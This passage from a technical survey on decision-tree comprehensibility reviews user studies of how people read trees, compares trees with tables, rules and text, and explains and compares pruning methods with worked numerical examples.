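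Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers. In "classify", the reader placed an animal in a class. In "explain", the reader said which of the animal's attributes would have to change to put it in a different class, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant. In the terms above, this is closer to altering the result than to explaining it. In "validate", the reader checked a general statement about a class against the tree. In "discover", the reader looked for an unusual property of some members of a class, such as birds that don't fly.

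| Task | Questions | Average time per answer | Correct, all readers | Correct, data-mining experts | Correct, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% | 99% | about 97% |
| Explain | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Validate | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% | no difference | no difference |
| Discover | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

People can classify a case by hand with trees of this size. But readers got more than a quarter of the "discover" questions wrong, and students more than a third, which testing only classification would not have revealed. "Discover" is also the task closest to what a specialist does when looking for something new or suspicious in a tree.

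Piltaver and colleagues found that question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question, slowed readers most. They compared classification questions that differed by one step in question depth, using trees with the same number of leaves and branches per test. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and readers rated it significantly harder in 16. Question depth did not affect the share of correct answers, which was close to 100% anyway. Adding leaves had a weaker effect, and almost none when the answer was near the top of the tree.

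That makes sense, since someone classifying an animal never looks at most of the leaves. The gap between the two effects was smaller in "validate" and "discover", where the reader has to examine more of the tree. Average path length is therefore a better guide for a tree that people will use on one case at a time, and the number of leaves for a tree that someone has to review as a whole. (The times for "explain" are less informative, because the number of mouse clicks the answer required was equal to the question depth.)

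The same readers also compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally comprehensible and 3 means that one tree is much more comprehensible. Their strongest preference, averaging 2.31, was for a drawn tree over an indented plain-text version. They preferred 4 leaves to 10 by 1.92, and meaningful names to arbitrary ones by 1.54. Depth alone made almost no difference. Two trees with nine leaves each, one two tests deep and the other four, differed by 0.15 on this scale. Readers divided into two groups over the type of test, one preferring yes-no tests and the other three-way tests.

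The preference for real names fits with the structured approach to chess, in which experts named every subproblem, but it rests on a single comparison and on opinion. The evidence on wording comes from performance. Readers were slower and made more mistakes when verifying a negated statement, and negation had a larger effect than question depth, leaves or branches. So a builder may gain more from rewording "not without shelter" as "sheltered" than from removing a leaf.

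### Whether size is a good measure

Researchers have practical reasons for using size to measure comprehensibility. Anyone can count leaves and get the same answer, and a learning program can count them thousands of times while it searches for a tree, but it can't consult a reader each time. Size also predicts readers' opinions very well. When Piltaver's readers rated 11 trees for comprehensibility, the correlation between the average rating and the number of leaves was 0.97. It was 0.88 for nodes and 0.57 for depth. Piltaver's own measures, c₁ and c₂, reached 0.74 and 0.90 with equal weights, so neither did better than counting leaves.

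An earlier survey gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in *User-Oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, showed 50 students pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning programs and asked which was easier to understand. The students tended to find the more complex models less understandable, but only in some cases. They gave their opinions without having to use the models.

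The 0.97 correlation should also be interpreted cautiously because it comes from 11 trees with 3 to 10 leaves. They were all on the same subject and in the same style, so little except size could vary, and on average readers rated none of them as difficult. The correlation is with how hard the trees looked, whereas the time readers needed depended more on where the answer was.

The opposing argument is that a tree can be too small for readers to learn enough from it. The standard example uses a public collection of 8,124 mushroom descriptions, each labeled edible or poisonous. A tree with one test classifies about 98.5% of them correctly. It labels a mushroom edible if it has no smell or smells of almond or anise, and poisonous if it has any other smell. No tree with a test can be smaller, and anyone could memorize this one. But all 120 of its mistakes are odorless poisonous mushrooms that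 it labels edible. About one in 29 of the odorless mushrooms is poisonous, and a forager couldn't tell which from the tree. A mushroom expert would also learn nothing from it about gills, spores or stalks.

A small tree can mislead when its leaves differ in reliability. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, point out that a member of the public may read each leaf as a rule that holds. In their example, a tree predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. One leaf predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior offenses will reoffend. On new cases, that leaf is right 60% of the time, so a judge who relied on this short, clear rule would be wrong about two in five of the defendants it covers.

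Their remedy is to measure leaf accuracy, the accuracy of the worst leaf in the tree. On another data set, two trees with similar overall accuracy had worst leaves that were right on 57.1% and 86.5% of new cases. Leaf accuracy is useful to print beside a tree, but it would not have revealed the mushroom problem. That tree's "edible" leaf is right 97% of the time, and it is unacceptable because a wrong answer could poison someone.

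Nemecek and colleagues still limit their own trees to a depth of four, partly so that each fits on a sheet of A4 paper. They also cite Feldman (2000), who found that people can understand logical rules with up to five to nine conditions, a range that includes Shapiro's limit of about seven tests. They therefore treat size as a consideration, and add a requirement about the information the leaves must contain for the reader.

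It seems to me the wrong dispute to resolve in favor of either measure, because the two sides are answering different questions.

Counting leaves is a sensible way to choose between two trees that give the same answers with the same attributes, since the larger one only makes the reader do more work. When the trees differ in their answers or attributes, a leaf count doesn't show whether the smaller one contains enough information to be useful, or whether its attributes mean anything to a specialist. For example, people found ASSISTANT's trees harder to understand than ID3's, even though ASSISTANT's were smaller.

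### Trees compared with tables, rules and text

A reader who struggles with a tree might do better with the same knowledge in another form. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables, trees and rules. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions with a class for each, and in the single-hit kind, exactly one entry applies to any case. Readers classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded correct answers, time and confidence, and the results favored the tables.

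The readers were all business students who had never used any of the formats, and the models had only two classes. Piltaver's group found large differences on some tasks between novices and people used to trees, so the advantage of tables might shrink with practice. But a domain expert who sees a tree for the first time is a novice at reading trees, so a small table is worth trying for that reader.

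Trees have generally done at least as well as rules. The students in Allahyari and Lavesson's survey found trees easier to understand. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested how well 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could answer questions about two simplified versions of a complex model that predicts diabetes risk. One was a 31-node surrogate tree, meaning a small tree trained to imitate the complex model. The other was a rule list, in which each rule applies only if none of the rules above it does.

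Some of the five questions asked for the risk of a particular kind of patient. Another asked which group a hospital should choose for a program to help smokers quit, if it wanted to reduce diabetes. To answer that question, students had to find the part of the model where smoking affected the risk. Overall, the students were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the rule list, although the tree was much larger.

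The order of the rules seems to have caused much of the trouble. On one question, 65% of students saw that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. On the matching question about the tree, 91% were right, even though the tree was the larger model. Readers of a rule list have to remember every condition that has already failed, while in a tree they can see which branches no longer apply.

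The students then answered three questions about a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. This time the comparison was between a 15-node tree and a set of separate if-then rules, and the difference was not significant. One question involved looking for an error by checking whether the model's choice of action depended on the cart's position. In theory it shouldn't, but it did, so a reader who noticed this would have found a real weakness in the program.

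These results apply to one tree and one set of rules for each problem. Bastani and colleagues had to change the wording and possible answers to suit each format, so the questions were not equally difficult. They were also testing their own method for producing trees.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) compares a tree, a decision list and a simplified neural network on the same balancing problem. Fifteen participants worked out by hand what each model would do in five situations. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable and usable. The paper reports ratings and times but not how many answers were correct, so it is unclear whether the faster answers were also accurate.

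A larger experiment shows why that omission matters. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) recruited 231 people online and showed them videos of a simulated car on a highway. Each person predicted the car's next actions in four videos without help, then in four more with an explanation of how the car makes decisions. Each person saw only one type of explanation: a tree, a description in ordinary text, a simplified and indented text, or a short computer program.

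People with the tree predicted best. The researchers estimate that tree readers got about 1.3 more answers right out of four than readers of the simplified text, and 1.1 more than readers of the ordinary text. Yet readers of the simplified text rated their explanation significantly more useful than tree readers rated theirs, so a team relying on a questionnaire would have chosen the format that led to more mistakes.

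Participants with little computing experience, however, had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. (The score also accounted for confidence and how well the person had done without help.) One reader of the program wrote that it had made them "second guess" their first answer. Many physicians, lawyers and chess masters have little computing experience, so the average result may not apply to them. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that no single format will suit everyone.

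### One path or the whole tree

A specialist who only wants to know about one patient may not need the whole tree. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compares one-path and whole-tree explanations for trees that predict coronary heart disease. A one-path explanation states the conditions that apply to the patient. In the paper's example, Mr. Bender is at high risk because his weight is not in the healthy range and he drinks more than a certain amount, "even if" he isn't a heavy smoker and his cholesterol isn't high. The whole-tree explanation lists every rule that leads to high risk and adds that Mr. Bender meets the fourth.

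The researchers analyzed answers from 49 people recruited online. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation, each for a smaller tree with 6 leaves and a larger one with 9 or 10. They rated each explanation and marked the attributes they thought the model used. The error is the share of attributes they wrongly marked or left out.

| Explanation | Average rating for understanding (0 to 1) | Average error (0 to 1) |
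|---|---|---|
| One path, smaller tree | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| One path, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Whole tree, smaller tree | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Whole tree, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.30 |

People rated how strongly they agreed that they understood how the model would behave for another patient. The ratings barely changed, and the differences were not significant, but the error more than quadrupled from the first row to the last. The explanation with the most errors had the highest rating. People who had seen one path agreed almost as strongly as those who had seen the whole tree, even though one path shows very little about other patients.

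The comparison is unfair to the whole tree. The correct answer for a one-path explanation was the set of attributes on that path, but for the whole tree it was every attribute in the tree, so readers had more to remember and more to leave out. Readers also never had to predict the result for a second patient, a task where the whole tree should help. The larger trees also contained rules that contradicted common expectations, such as a healthy weight appearing in a rule for high risk. The explanations introduced these conditions with "even if", and around half of the readers or more then left the attribute out, so some of the extra error comes from the wording.

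Preferences also varied widely. Sivaprasad and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups: 11 people strongly preferred one path, 16 strongly preferred the whole tree, and 22 leaned toward the whole tree but rated the two similarly. All three groups made more errors with the whole tree.

### How few of the readers were domain experts

None of these experiments tested a group of specialists on a tree from their own field. The "experts" in Piltaver's study were experts in data mining. Bastani's readers were machine learning students answering questions about diabetes, and over 80% of the people who read about heart disease were aged 30 or under. The closest to a test with a specialist was an interview in which Bastani's group showed a physician the diabetes tree. One branch assigned a lower risk to patients with unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician suggested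 this was because these patients had recently seen a doctor and received advice. None of the questions put to the 46 students required that kind of knowledge.

Domain experts could do better or worse than these readers. Many of the mistakes about heart disease came from confusing one cholesterol measurement with another, which a cardiologist would be unlikely to do. But a cardiologist may never have used a decision tree, and the students in Piltaver's study did much worse than the data miners at "discover". Experts may also answer from what they already know without looking at the tree. The animal questions carried some of this risk, since most people can recognize a bird without help. Whether experts believe a tree they can follow is a separate question.

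Findings about how people read trees, such as that deep paths and negated statements make them harder to read, probably apply to specialists too, because they concern work that every reader has to do. The rankings of formats are less certain to apply, since they already varied with the reader's background among non-specialists. The only reliable way to find out whether a particular group of experts can follow a particular tree is to test them on it.

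### A short protocol

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) recommend that evaluators start with a theory of what an explanation should achieve, then choose the use case, participants and measurements to test that theory. A small test for a decision tree could go as follows.

1. **Choose the task the expert will really do.** In *EUCA* (2021), a guide to designing explanations, Jin, Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts house prices. A seller may want to know how to raise the price, while a realtor may want to know why the model disagrees with their own estimate. If a nurse will use the tree for one patient at a time, test classification. If a committee will approve the tree, swap the classes at one or two leaves and see whether the members notice.

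2. **Fix a pass mark before the test.** It has to be higher than the score of someone who ignores the tree. In the rook ending, a player who always answered "won" would be right about 62% of positions. Experts may do far better than that from their own knowledge, so have them answer a comparable set of cases without the tree first, as Tambwekar's group did. The number of cases matters too. A reader who makes no mistakes in 20 cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 cases and no mistakes, the limit falls to about 5%.

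3. **Test on unseen cases, and choose them by leaf.** The reader should not have met the cases during practice. A random sample will consist mostly of cases from the common leaves. Only 48 of the 209,718 rook positions reach the stalemate leaf, for example, so a sample of 60 would almost certainly contain none. Include at least one case for each leaf, and some where the tree's answer will surprise the expert, because those show whether the expert is actually following it.

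4. **Record errors as well as ratings.** Ask readers to mark the path they took, so that you can see the test at which they went wrong. If several of them take the wrong branch at the same test, its name or wording is probably at fault, and changing that is easier than growing a new tree. Keep the ratings, since people may refuse to use a tree they dislike, but don't let a high rating make up for a failed test.

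## Pruning branches from a grown tree

If readers fail a comprehension test on a learned tree, the easiest remedy is pruning, which replaces a branch (a test in the tree and everything below it) with a single leaf. The leaf usually assigns the most common class among the training cases that reach it. Pruning needs no expert and no new attributes, so it makes sense to try it before more laborious remedies.

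Quinlan's *Simplifying Decision Trees* appeared as an MIT memo in December 1986 and as a journal article in 1987. According to Frank's *Pruning Decision Trees and Lists* (2000), it was the first comparison of pruning methods. Quinlan doubted that opaque trees count as knowledge, and wanted to simplify them without making them less accurate. He compared four ways to do this on trees from a variety of domains. Three cut branches: cost-complexity, reduced-error and pessimistic pruning. The fourth converts the tree to production rules, which the next section covers.

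The condition about accuracy shaped most of the later research. Pruning methods from this research keep a branch if it seems to improve the classification of new cases and cut it otherwise, without ever measuring whether anyone can read the pruned tree.

### Stopping early or cutting back

A program can also keep a tree small by stopping its growth early. It might stop splitting when a subset has too few cases, when a chi-square test shows no link between any attribute and the class, or when the best available split gains too little information.

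A test that is useless alone can be essential in combination with another. If a case is positive when exactly one of A and B is true, testing either attribute first yields no gain, so a program that stops when the gain is too low will stop at once. *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees* (Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, 1997) raises this objection to stopping early and adds that a program that stops at small subsets can't learn genuine exceptions.

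Limiting depth is the crudest way to stop a tree's growth early, and it doesn't guarantee a small tree. Aha and Breslow (1998), in *Comparing Simplification Procedures for Decision Trees on an Economics Classification*, tested T2, a program that builds trees at most two tests deep, on economics data with 193 attributes and three classes. It produced a tree with 886 nodes, as many as there were training cases, and classified 89.5% of new cases correctly. An ordinary unpruned tree had about 160 nodes and classified 99.3% correctly. One of the two attributes in T2's tree was a date, which had so many values that nearly every case got its own leaf. When Aha and Breslow removed the date, T2 produced a tree with 112 nodes that made no mistakes.

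They recommended pruning after growth and reported finding no evidence that stopping early was practical. T2 was the only early-stopping program they tested, so this is weak evidence against early stopping in general. But the theoretical objection to it is sound, because a program that waits for the full tree can judge a test together with everything below it.

### Reduced-error pruning

This is the simplest of Quinlan's methods. It requires a pruning set, meaning classified cases that played no part in growing the tree.

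1. Set aside some of the cases, often about a third, and grow a full tree from the rest.
2. Run the pruning set through the tree. For every test, count the errors that its branch makes and the errors that a single leaf would make in its place.
3. Work upward from the bottom. Replace a branch with a leaf if

   errors of the leaf ≤ errors of the branch

4. Consider a test only after dealing with everything below it, and finish at the root.

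Frank illustrates this with a tree of five tests and a pruning set of only five cases. One of the lowest branches makes one error where a leaf would make none, so the leaf replaces it. The same happens to a second branch. The test above these two now makes no errors and a leaf there would make one, so the test stays. A third low branch becomes a leaf and the root stays, which leaves two of the five tests.

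Esposito and colleagues prove that, of all the trees obtainable by cutting branches, the pruned tree has the fewest errors on the pruning set and is the smallest with that number of errors. Their proof relies on the total error count being the sum of the errors in separate branches, so the best choice within each branch gives the best tree overall.

Quinlan described reduced error pruning in words and never wrote it out as an algorithm. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (Elomaa and Kääriäinen, 2011) reports several different procedures in use under that name. Some researchers label the new leaves with the majority class of the training cases, and others use the majority class of the pruning cases. In one of the paper's examples, the first choice reduces the whole tree to one leaf, while the second keeps a test at the root.

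Reduced-error pruning can also remove tests that matter only in rare cases. If no pruning case reaches a branch, the branch and the leaf that would replace it both make no errors, so the method prunes the branch. In the top-level tree for Shapiro's rook ending, the last two tests, for stalemate and for a delayed skewer, settle only 149 of the 209,718 positions. A pruning set of 1,000 random positions has about an even chance of containing none of those 149. If it contained none, pruning would delete both tests, and the tree would give the wrong answer for every stalemate. A chess player would notice this immediately, but accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

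### Cost-complexity pruning

Leo Breiman and three colleagues introduced cost-complexity pruning in 1984 with CART, their program for growing trees. It ranks branches by how much accuracy on the training data they provide for each leaf they add. For a branch with L leaves, the value is

α = (R(leaf) − R(branch)) / (L − 1)

where R is the number of errors divided by the total number of training cases. The procedure has two stages.

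1. Calculate α for every branch, cut the branch or branches with the lowest value, and repeat on the smaller tree until only the root is left. This gives a series of trees of decreasing size.
2. Estimate the error of each tree in the series on cases that did not help to grow it, and choose one.

Suppose a tree has 200 training cases and two branches that might be worth cutting:

| | Branch A | Branch B |
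|---|---|---|
| Training cases that reach it | 60 | 40 |
| Leaves | 5 | 2 |
| Errors as a branch | 4 | 3 |
| Errors as a single leaf | 10 | 5 |

For A, α is (10/200 − 4/200) / 4 = 0.0075. For B, it is (5/200 − 3/200) / 1 = 0.01. A has the lower value, so it is pruned first.

This doesn't yet mean that A should go, because the first stage only puts the cuts in order. The second determines how many to make. With plenty of data, it can test the pruned trees on a separate set of cases. Otherwise it uses cross-validation, which divides the training data into, say, ten parts, grows an extra tree without each part, and tests that tree on the part left out. The program then has to match the ten extra series of pruned trees with the original series by their α values. Esposito and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees that trees with matching α values have the same error.

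Breiman's group also noticed that the size of the most accurate tree in the series could vary a lot from one sample to another, so they suggested the one-standard-error rule, which selects the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. With N test cases and an error rate of e, the standard error is √(e(1 − e)/N). If the best tree misclassifies 20 of 100 test cases, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and the rule selects the smallest tree with an error of at most 24%.

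Quinlan, whom Frank quotes, objected that it is unclear why this formula should be better than another, such as the error rate multiplied by the number of leaves. He also said it seems odd to build the series with one criterion and then choose from it with a different one.

The series also leaves out most of the possible trees. In the example, it contains a tree without A and, later, one without A or B. It can't contain a tree that keeps A and loses B, even if that tree would do best on new cases.

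### Pessimistic pruning and its successor in C4.5

Quinlan's third method needs no extra cases. It uses the training errors, but since a tree always looks too good on the data it came from, it adds half an error for every leaf. A single leaf with e errors counts as e + ½. A branch with L leaves and e errors counts as

E = e + L/2

Quinlan found that this correction alone rarely led to a cut, so he made cutting easier by adding a standard error to the branch's side. If n cases reach the branch, a leaf replaces it when

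e(leaf) + ½ ≤ E + √(E(n − E)/n)

The program starts at the root. If it cuts a branch, it doesn't examine anything inside it.

For A, the leaf counts as 10.5 errors. The branch counts as 4 + 5/2 = 6.5, and adding the standard error of 2.41 gives 8.91. Since 10.5 is more than 8.91, A stays. For B, the leaf counts as 5.5 errors. The branch counts as 3 + 2/2 = 4, and adding the standard error of 1.90 gives 5.90. Since 5.5 is less than 5.90, B is pruned.

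Cost-complexity pruning removes branch A before B, while pessimistic pruning keeps A and removes B. Branch A prevents six errors with four extra leaves, or 1.5 errors per leaf, while B prevents two errors with one extra leaf. Cost-complexity pruning compares these rates, and A's is lower. Pessimistic pruning subtracts half an error for each extra leaf, which leaves a net reduction of 4 errors for A and 1.5 for B. It keeps a branch only if this reduction exceeds one standard error. A's easily does, but B's does not, so it could be due to chance.

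Someone who has to read the tree might prefer cost-complexity pruning here, because if all the tests are yes-no questions, cutting A removes eight nodes and cutting B removes only two. But neither formula accounts for what the branches are about. If B contains the one exception that every specialist knows, cutting it will make the tree look wrong to them.

Pessimistic pruning works well on the damage that a single mistake in the data can cause. When someone mislabels one of the four overcast mornings in Quinlan's weather example, the tree grows a branch with two tests and three leaves to separate it. That branch counts as 1.5 errors plus a standard error of 0.97. A single leaf would make one error and count as 1.5, which is less than that total, so it replaces the branch. The same calculation keeps the tests of humidity and wind, and the tree returns from twelve nodes to its original eight.

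The half error per leaf has no theoretical basis, however, and it can fail badly. In *A Further Study of Pruning Methods in Decision Tree Induction*, Esposito's group describes 1,024 cases with 20 random yes-no attributes and randomly assigned classes. A program could grow a tree with 990 leaves that classifies every case correctly but has no predictive value. A good method should reduce it to one leaf. But this method counts 512.5 errors for the single leaf and 511 for the tree (495 plus a standard error of 16), so it does not replace the tree with the leaf.

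In C4.5, the successor to ID3, Quinlan replaced this method with error-based pruning, which treats the training cases at a leaf as a random sample and estimates how high the leaf's true error rate could plausibly be. For a leaf with e errors in n cases, it finds the error rate U at which the probability of e or fewer errors would be 25% (the user can change this figure). The predicted number of errors is then n × U. For a leaf with two cases and no errors, U is 50%, because the probability of classifying both cases correctly would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The predicted number of errors is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1. The method thus predicts a high error rate for very small leaves even when they have no errors on the training cases.

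The program works from the bottom up and compares the prediction for a single leaf with the sum of the predictions for the leaves in the branch. It also considers removing only the branch's top test and moving the largest sub-branch up into its place. None of the other methods can delete an unnecessary test from the middle of a path in this way.

Error-based pruning doesn't cut more than pessimistic pruning, although Quinlan described its estimate as far more pessimistic than the old one. Suppose that one of branch B's leaves has 38 cases with three errors and the other has two cases with none. The predicted errors are 4.97 and 1.00, which add up to 5.97. A single leaf in place of B would have five errors in 40 cases and a prediction of 7.20. Error-based pruning therefore keeps B, which pessimistic pruning cut, and it keeps A too. Esposito and colleagues explain that the pessimism raises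 the estimate for the leaf as well as for the branch, so much of it cancels out.

### Pruning by description length

Another approach treats pruning as a problem of writing a short message. A sender has to transmit the classes of all the training cases to a recipient who already knows their attributes. The sender can do this with a tree and a list of the cases it gets wrong. A larger tree takes more bits to describe but leaves fewer exceptions. Under the minimum description length principle, the best tree is the one that makes the whole message shortest, so a branch stays only if it saves more bits in exceptions than it takes to describe.

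Quinlan and Rivest (1989) were the first to apply this principle to decision trees. It needs no separate set of cases for pruning, and its supporters say it has no settings to adjust. Frank objects that the encoding of trees as bits is itself a setting, since a different code leads to different pruning, and that being unable to adjust it freely is a disadvantage.

### What the comparisons found

In Quinlan's comparison, cost-complexity pruning produced the smallest trees, but they were slightly less accurate than those from the other methods. Quinlan preferred pessimistic pruning because it needed no separate cases.

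In 1989 John Mingers compared these three methods with two more. Critical value pruning cuts branches whose tests scored below a threshold when the program chose them, unless a test further down scored above it. Minimum-error pruning, by Niblett and Bratko, adds one to each class's case count at a leaf before estimating the error, which moves the class proportions closer to equality. A later version moves them toward the proportions in the whole training set instead, and a parameter, m, controls how far they move. This version's designers suggested that a domain expert choose m after considering the noise in the data or looking at the resulting trees, which is one of the few times anyone gave the expert a part in pruning.

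Mingers found that the three methods using a separate pruning set (critical value, cost-complexity and reduced-error) were more accurate than the two that relied on the training data. He also combined the pruning methods with four ways of choosing tests and found that the best pruning method didn't depend on how the tree had been grown.

Esposito and colleagues, by contrast, found that methods with a separate pruning set did no better than the rest when that set had to come out of the training data. They tested nine versions of six pruning methods on 15 data sets, including iris flowers, glass fragments, hepatitis and several collections of heart patients. They divided each data set at random 25 times, making 3,375 experiments, and each time kept 30% of the cases for the final test. Methods that needed no pruning set grew their trees from the other 70%. The others used 49% for growing the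 tree and 21% for pruning.

The disagreement comes mainly from how much data each method received. Mingers gave every method the same training set but gave some of them an additional pruning set. Esposito's group gave every method the same total amount of data. Their comparison is fairer for anyone with a fixed number of cases, since cases set aside for pruning can't be used to grow the tree. Mingers also used a variant of reduced-error pruning that doesn't always find the most accurate tree.

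Pruning rarely reduced accuracy in Esposito's experiments, and did so consistently in only one domain, the recognition of digits on a faulty electronic display, where the data were sparse for such a complex problem. It tended to improve accuracy where one class was much more common than the others. On three of the medical data sets, unpruned trees were less accurate than always predicting the most common class. Where the classes were more evenly balanced, pruning usually made the trees smaller without making them more accurate.

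To judge whether a method cut too much or too little, Esposito's group also produced an ideal tree for each trial by applying reduced-error pruning to the test cases. A method being evaluated should not see the test cases, but using them here gives the best tree that pruning could have achieved on them. Unpruned trees were from 1.5 to more than ten times the size of the ideal tree. Error-based, minimum-error and critical value pruning generally left trees too large, while reduced-error pruning and the one-standard-error rule tended to make them too small.

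Frank accepts the first of these findings but doubts the second. The ideal trees contain branches that suit the test cases by chance, so a method can produce a smaller tree than the ideal one without cutting too much. Frank also disputes the claim that pessimistic and error-based pruning behave the same way. Their accuracy was similar, but pessimistic pruning gave significantly smaller trees on 14 of the 15 data sets.

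Breslow and Aha compared a wider range of simplification methods on eight standard data sets in 1997. Frank reports that C4.5 with error-based pruning generally did best, ahead of a program that pruned by description length. In Breslow and Aha's later work on the economics data, C4.5's pruning reduced the average tree from about 160 nodes to 71. They then tuned C4.5's settings for accuracy, and the trees shrank to about 20 nodes with no errors on new cases. But the tuned program had grouped attribute values into long lists, and the average size was about 218 when those values were counted too. Readers have to get through the lists, so 218 is a better guide to how much work the trees take to read.

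*MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning* (Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal, 1995) has the most useful results for readability because it gives tree size and error together. Some of these results appear below, with the average number of nodes first and the error on new cases second.

| Data set | Cost-complexity | C4.5's method | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 5.2 nodes, 14.9% | 38.2 nodes, 15.5% | 54.0 nodes, 15.8% |
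| Diabetes | 11.5 nodes, 25.4% | 65.5 nodes, 24.7% | 100.8 nodes, 27.0% |
| Satellite images | 90.0 nodes, 15.3% | 244.8 nodes, 14.8% | 319.0 nodes, 15.1% |
| Printed letters | 1,199.5 nodes, 15.7% | 1,266.3 nodes, 15.7% | 1,459.0 nodes, 15.1% |

The errors in each row are similar, but the tree sizes can differ tenfold. On the credit data, one method leaves a tree small enough to memorize and another leaves 54 nodes, and the smaller tree is slightly more accurate. Mehta and colleagues designed their own description-length method to be fast as well. It gave smaller trees than C4.5's method and pessimistic pruning, with similar errors. It also ran about ten times faster than cost-complexity pruning, though cost-complexity pruning still gave the smallest trees.

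Almost any of these methods will do if only accuracy matters. Someone who wants a specialist to read the tree should start with cost-complexity pruning, probably with the one-standard-error rule, and check how much accuracy it loses. Even this may leave a tree too large for a specialist to read, like the one with 1,200 nodes in the last row of the table.

### Why a tree without noise keeps its size

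All these methods are meant to find branches that reflect accidents in the data. A complete database of a chess endgame contains no such accidents, since every position has one correct class, and a fully accurate tree has no branch that is there by mistake. More generally, Frank points out that if the cases at every leaf truly belong to a single class, any pruning will make the tree less accurate on future cases.

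Quinlan's 177-node tree for rook against knight, which the chess master found opaque, was built for a problem of this kind. Pruning could have made it smaller only by making it misclassify some positions, and the training-data methods might well have done so. When no leaf has any errors, pessimistic pruning removes every pair of leaves that exists to separate one exceptional case from the rest, because it can't distinguish a mislabeled example from a rare but correct one, such as the exceptions in this endgame.

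Pruning also can't fix a tree that is large because of its form. The tree for "(A and B) or (C and D)" contains the tests of C and D twice. A reader would like to merge the two copies, but pruning can only delete one of them. Deleting the copy for cases where A is true and B is false would save two tests but give the wrong answer for one of the 16 combinations. Nor does pruning change the order of the tests, so a poorly chosen root test stays unless the whole tree is reduced to a leaf. Making such trees smaller requires another form, a better search, or deliberately accepting some errors.

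### Trees that grow with the data

Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, found that pruning often fails to stop a tree from growing on noisy data once there is nothing more to learn. They took 19 data sets and five pruning methods, and grew trees from 5% of the training cases, then 10%, and so on up to all of them. For each data set, they looked for the point at which accuracy came within one percentage point of its final value.

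With error-based pruning, accuracy reached that point in 16 of the 19 data sets before the program had used all the cases. In all 16, the pruned trees kept growing afterward, often nearly linearly as cases were added. Trees grown from only the cases needed to reach that point were on average 38% smaller than trees grown from all the cases, and their accuracy was on average less than 0.2 percentage points lower. Accuracy was higher with fewer cases in eight of these data sets and lower in the other eight.

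This is awkward for anyone who wants a readable tree, because more data normally seems like a good thing. It also suggests an easy way to simplify a tree, by discarding some of the training cases at random. Oates and Jensen recommend that researchers use this as a baseline. They examined one program that removes suspicious cases before growing a tree, and found that much of the reduction in size came from having fewer cases.

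Frank shows how the growth happens, using data that contains no pattern to learn. Each case had ten random yes-no attributes and a random class, so the right tree was a single leaf. Frank grew trees from two-thirds of the cases and used the rest for reduced-error pruning, repeating this 100 times for each of ten sample sizes. The pruned trees were too large at every sample size, and they grew as the number of cases increased. A larger sample produces an unpruned tree with more branches, and some of those branches will fit the pruning cases by chance.

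Working from the bottom up makes this worse. By the time the program considers a branch, it has already trimmed the lower parts to suit the pruning cases. This trimming can only have reduced the branch's errors on those cases, while the errors of the leaf that might replace it are unchanged. As Elomaa and Kääriäinen explain, each cut lower down therefore makes the branch above more likely to be kept. Oates and Jensen found that this bias was greatest with large trees and small pruning sets.

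Frank's remedy is to keep a branch only if it passes a further test, which checks that the match between its answers and the pruning cases is unlikely to be due to chance. Cross-validation sets how strict the test should be for each data set. On 27 data sets, this made the trees significantly smaller in 24 cases. Accuracy was significantly lower in five and higher in one, always by a small amount. A stricter version added the one-standard-error rule. Four of the data sets show the range of results, again with the number of nodes followed by the accuracy:

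| Data set | Reduced-error pruning | With significance test | With stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 34.3 nodes, 84.3% | 10.1 nodes, 85.0% | 3.7 nodes, 85.5% |
| Breast cancer | 48.6 nodes, 68.8% | 11.7 nodes, 69.3% | 2.3 nodes, 69.7% |
| Hearing disorders | 40.2 nodes, 72.8% | 38.1 nodes, 72.2% | 31.0 nodes, 70.0% |
| Spoken vowels | 280.9 nodes, 71.6% | 280.9 nodes, 71.6% | 280.9 nodes, 71.6% |

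An average of 2.3 nodes means that the breast cancer tree was usually just a leaf, which gives every patient the same prediction. A doctor can learn nothing from it about individual patients, but the 48-node tree was worse, because it contained dozens of apparent findings and was slightly less accurate than giving every patient the same prediction. The vowel tree, by contrast, kept 281 nodes even under the strict test, so a more careful pruning method won't make it readable.

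### Recognizing too much and too little pruning

A tree with too little pruning does much better on its training cases than on new ones. Many of its leaves hold only a few cases, and its lower branches change when it is grown again from a different sample. Oates and Jensen's experiment provides a direct check, which is to remove a random fifth of the training cases and grow the tree again with the same pruning method. If the tree becomes clearly smaller but stays equally accurate on new cases, the missing branches were probably not worth reading.

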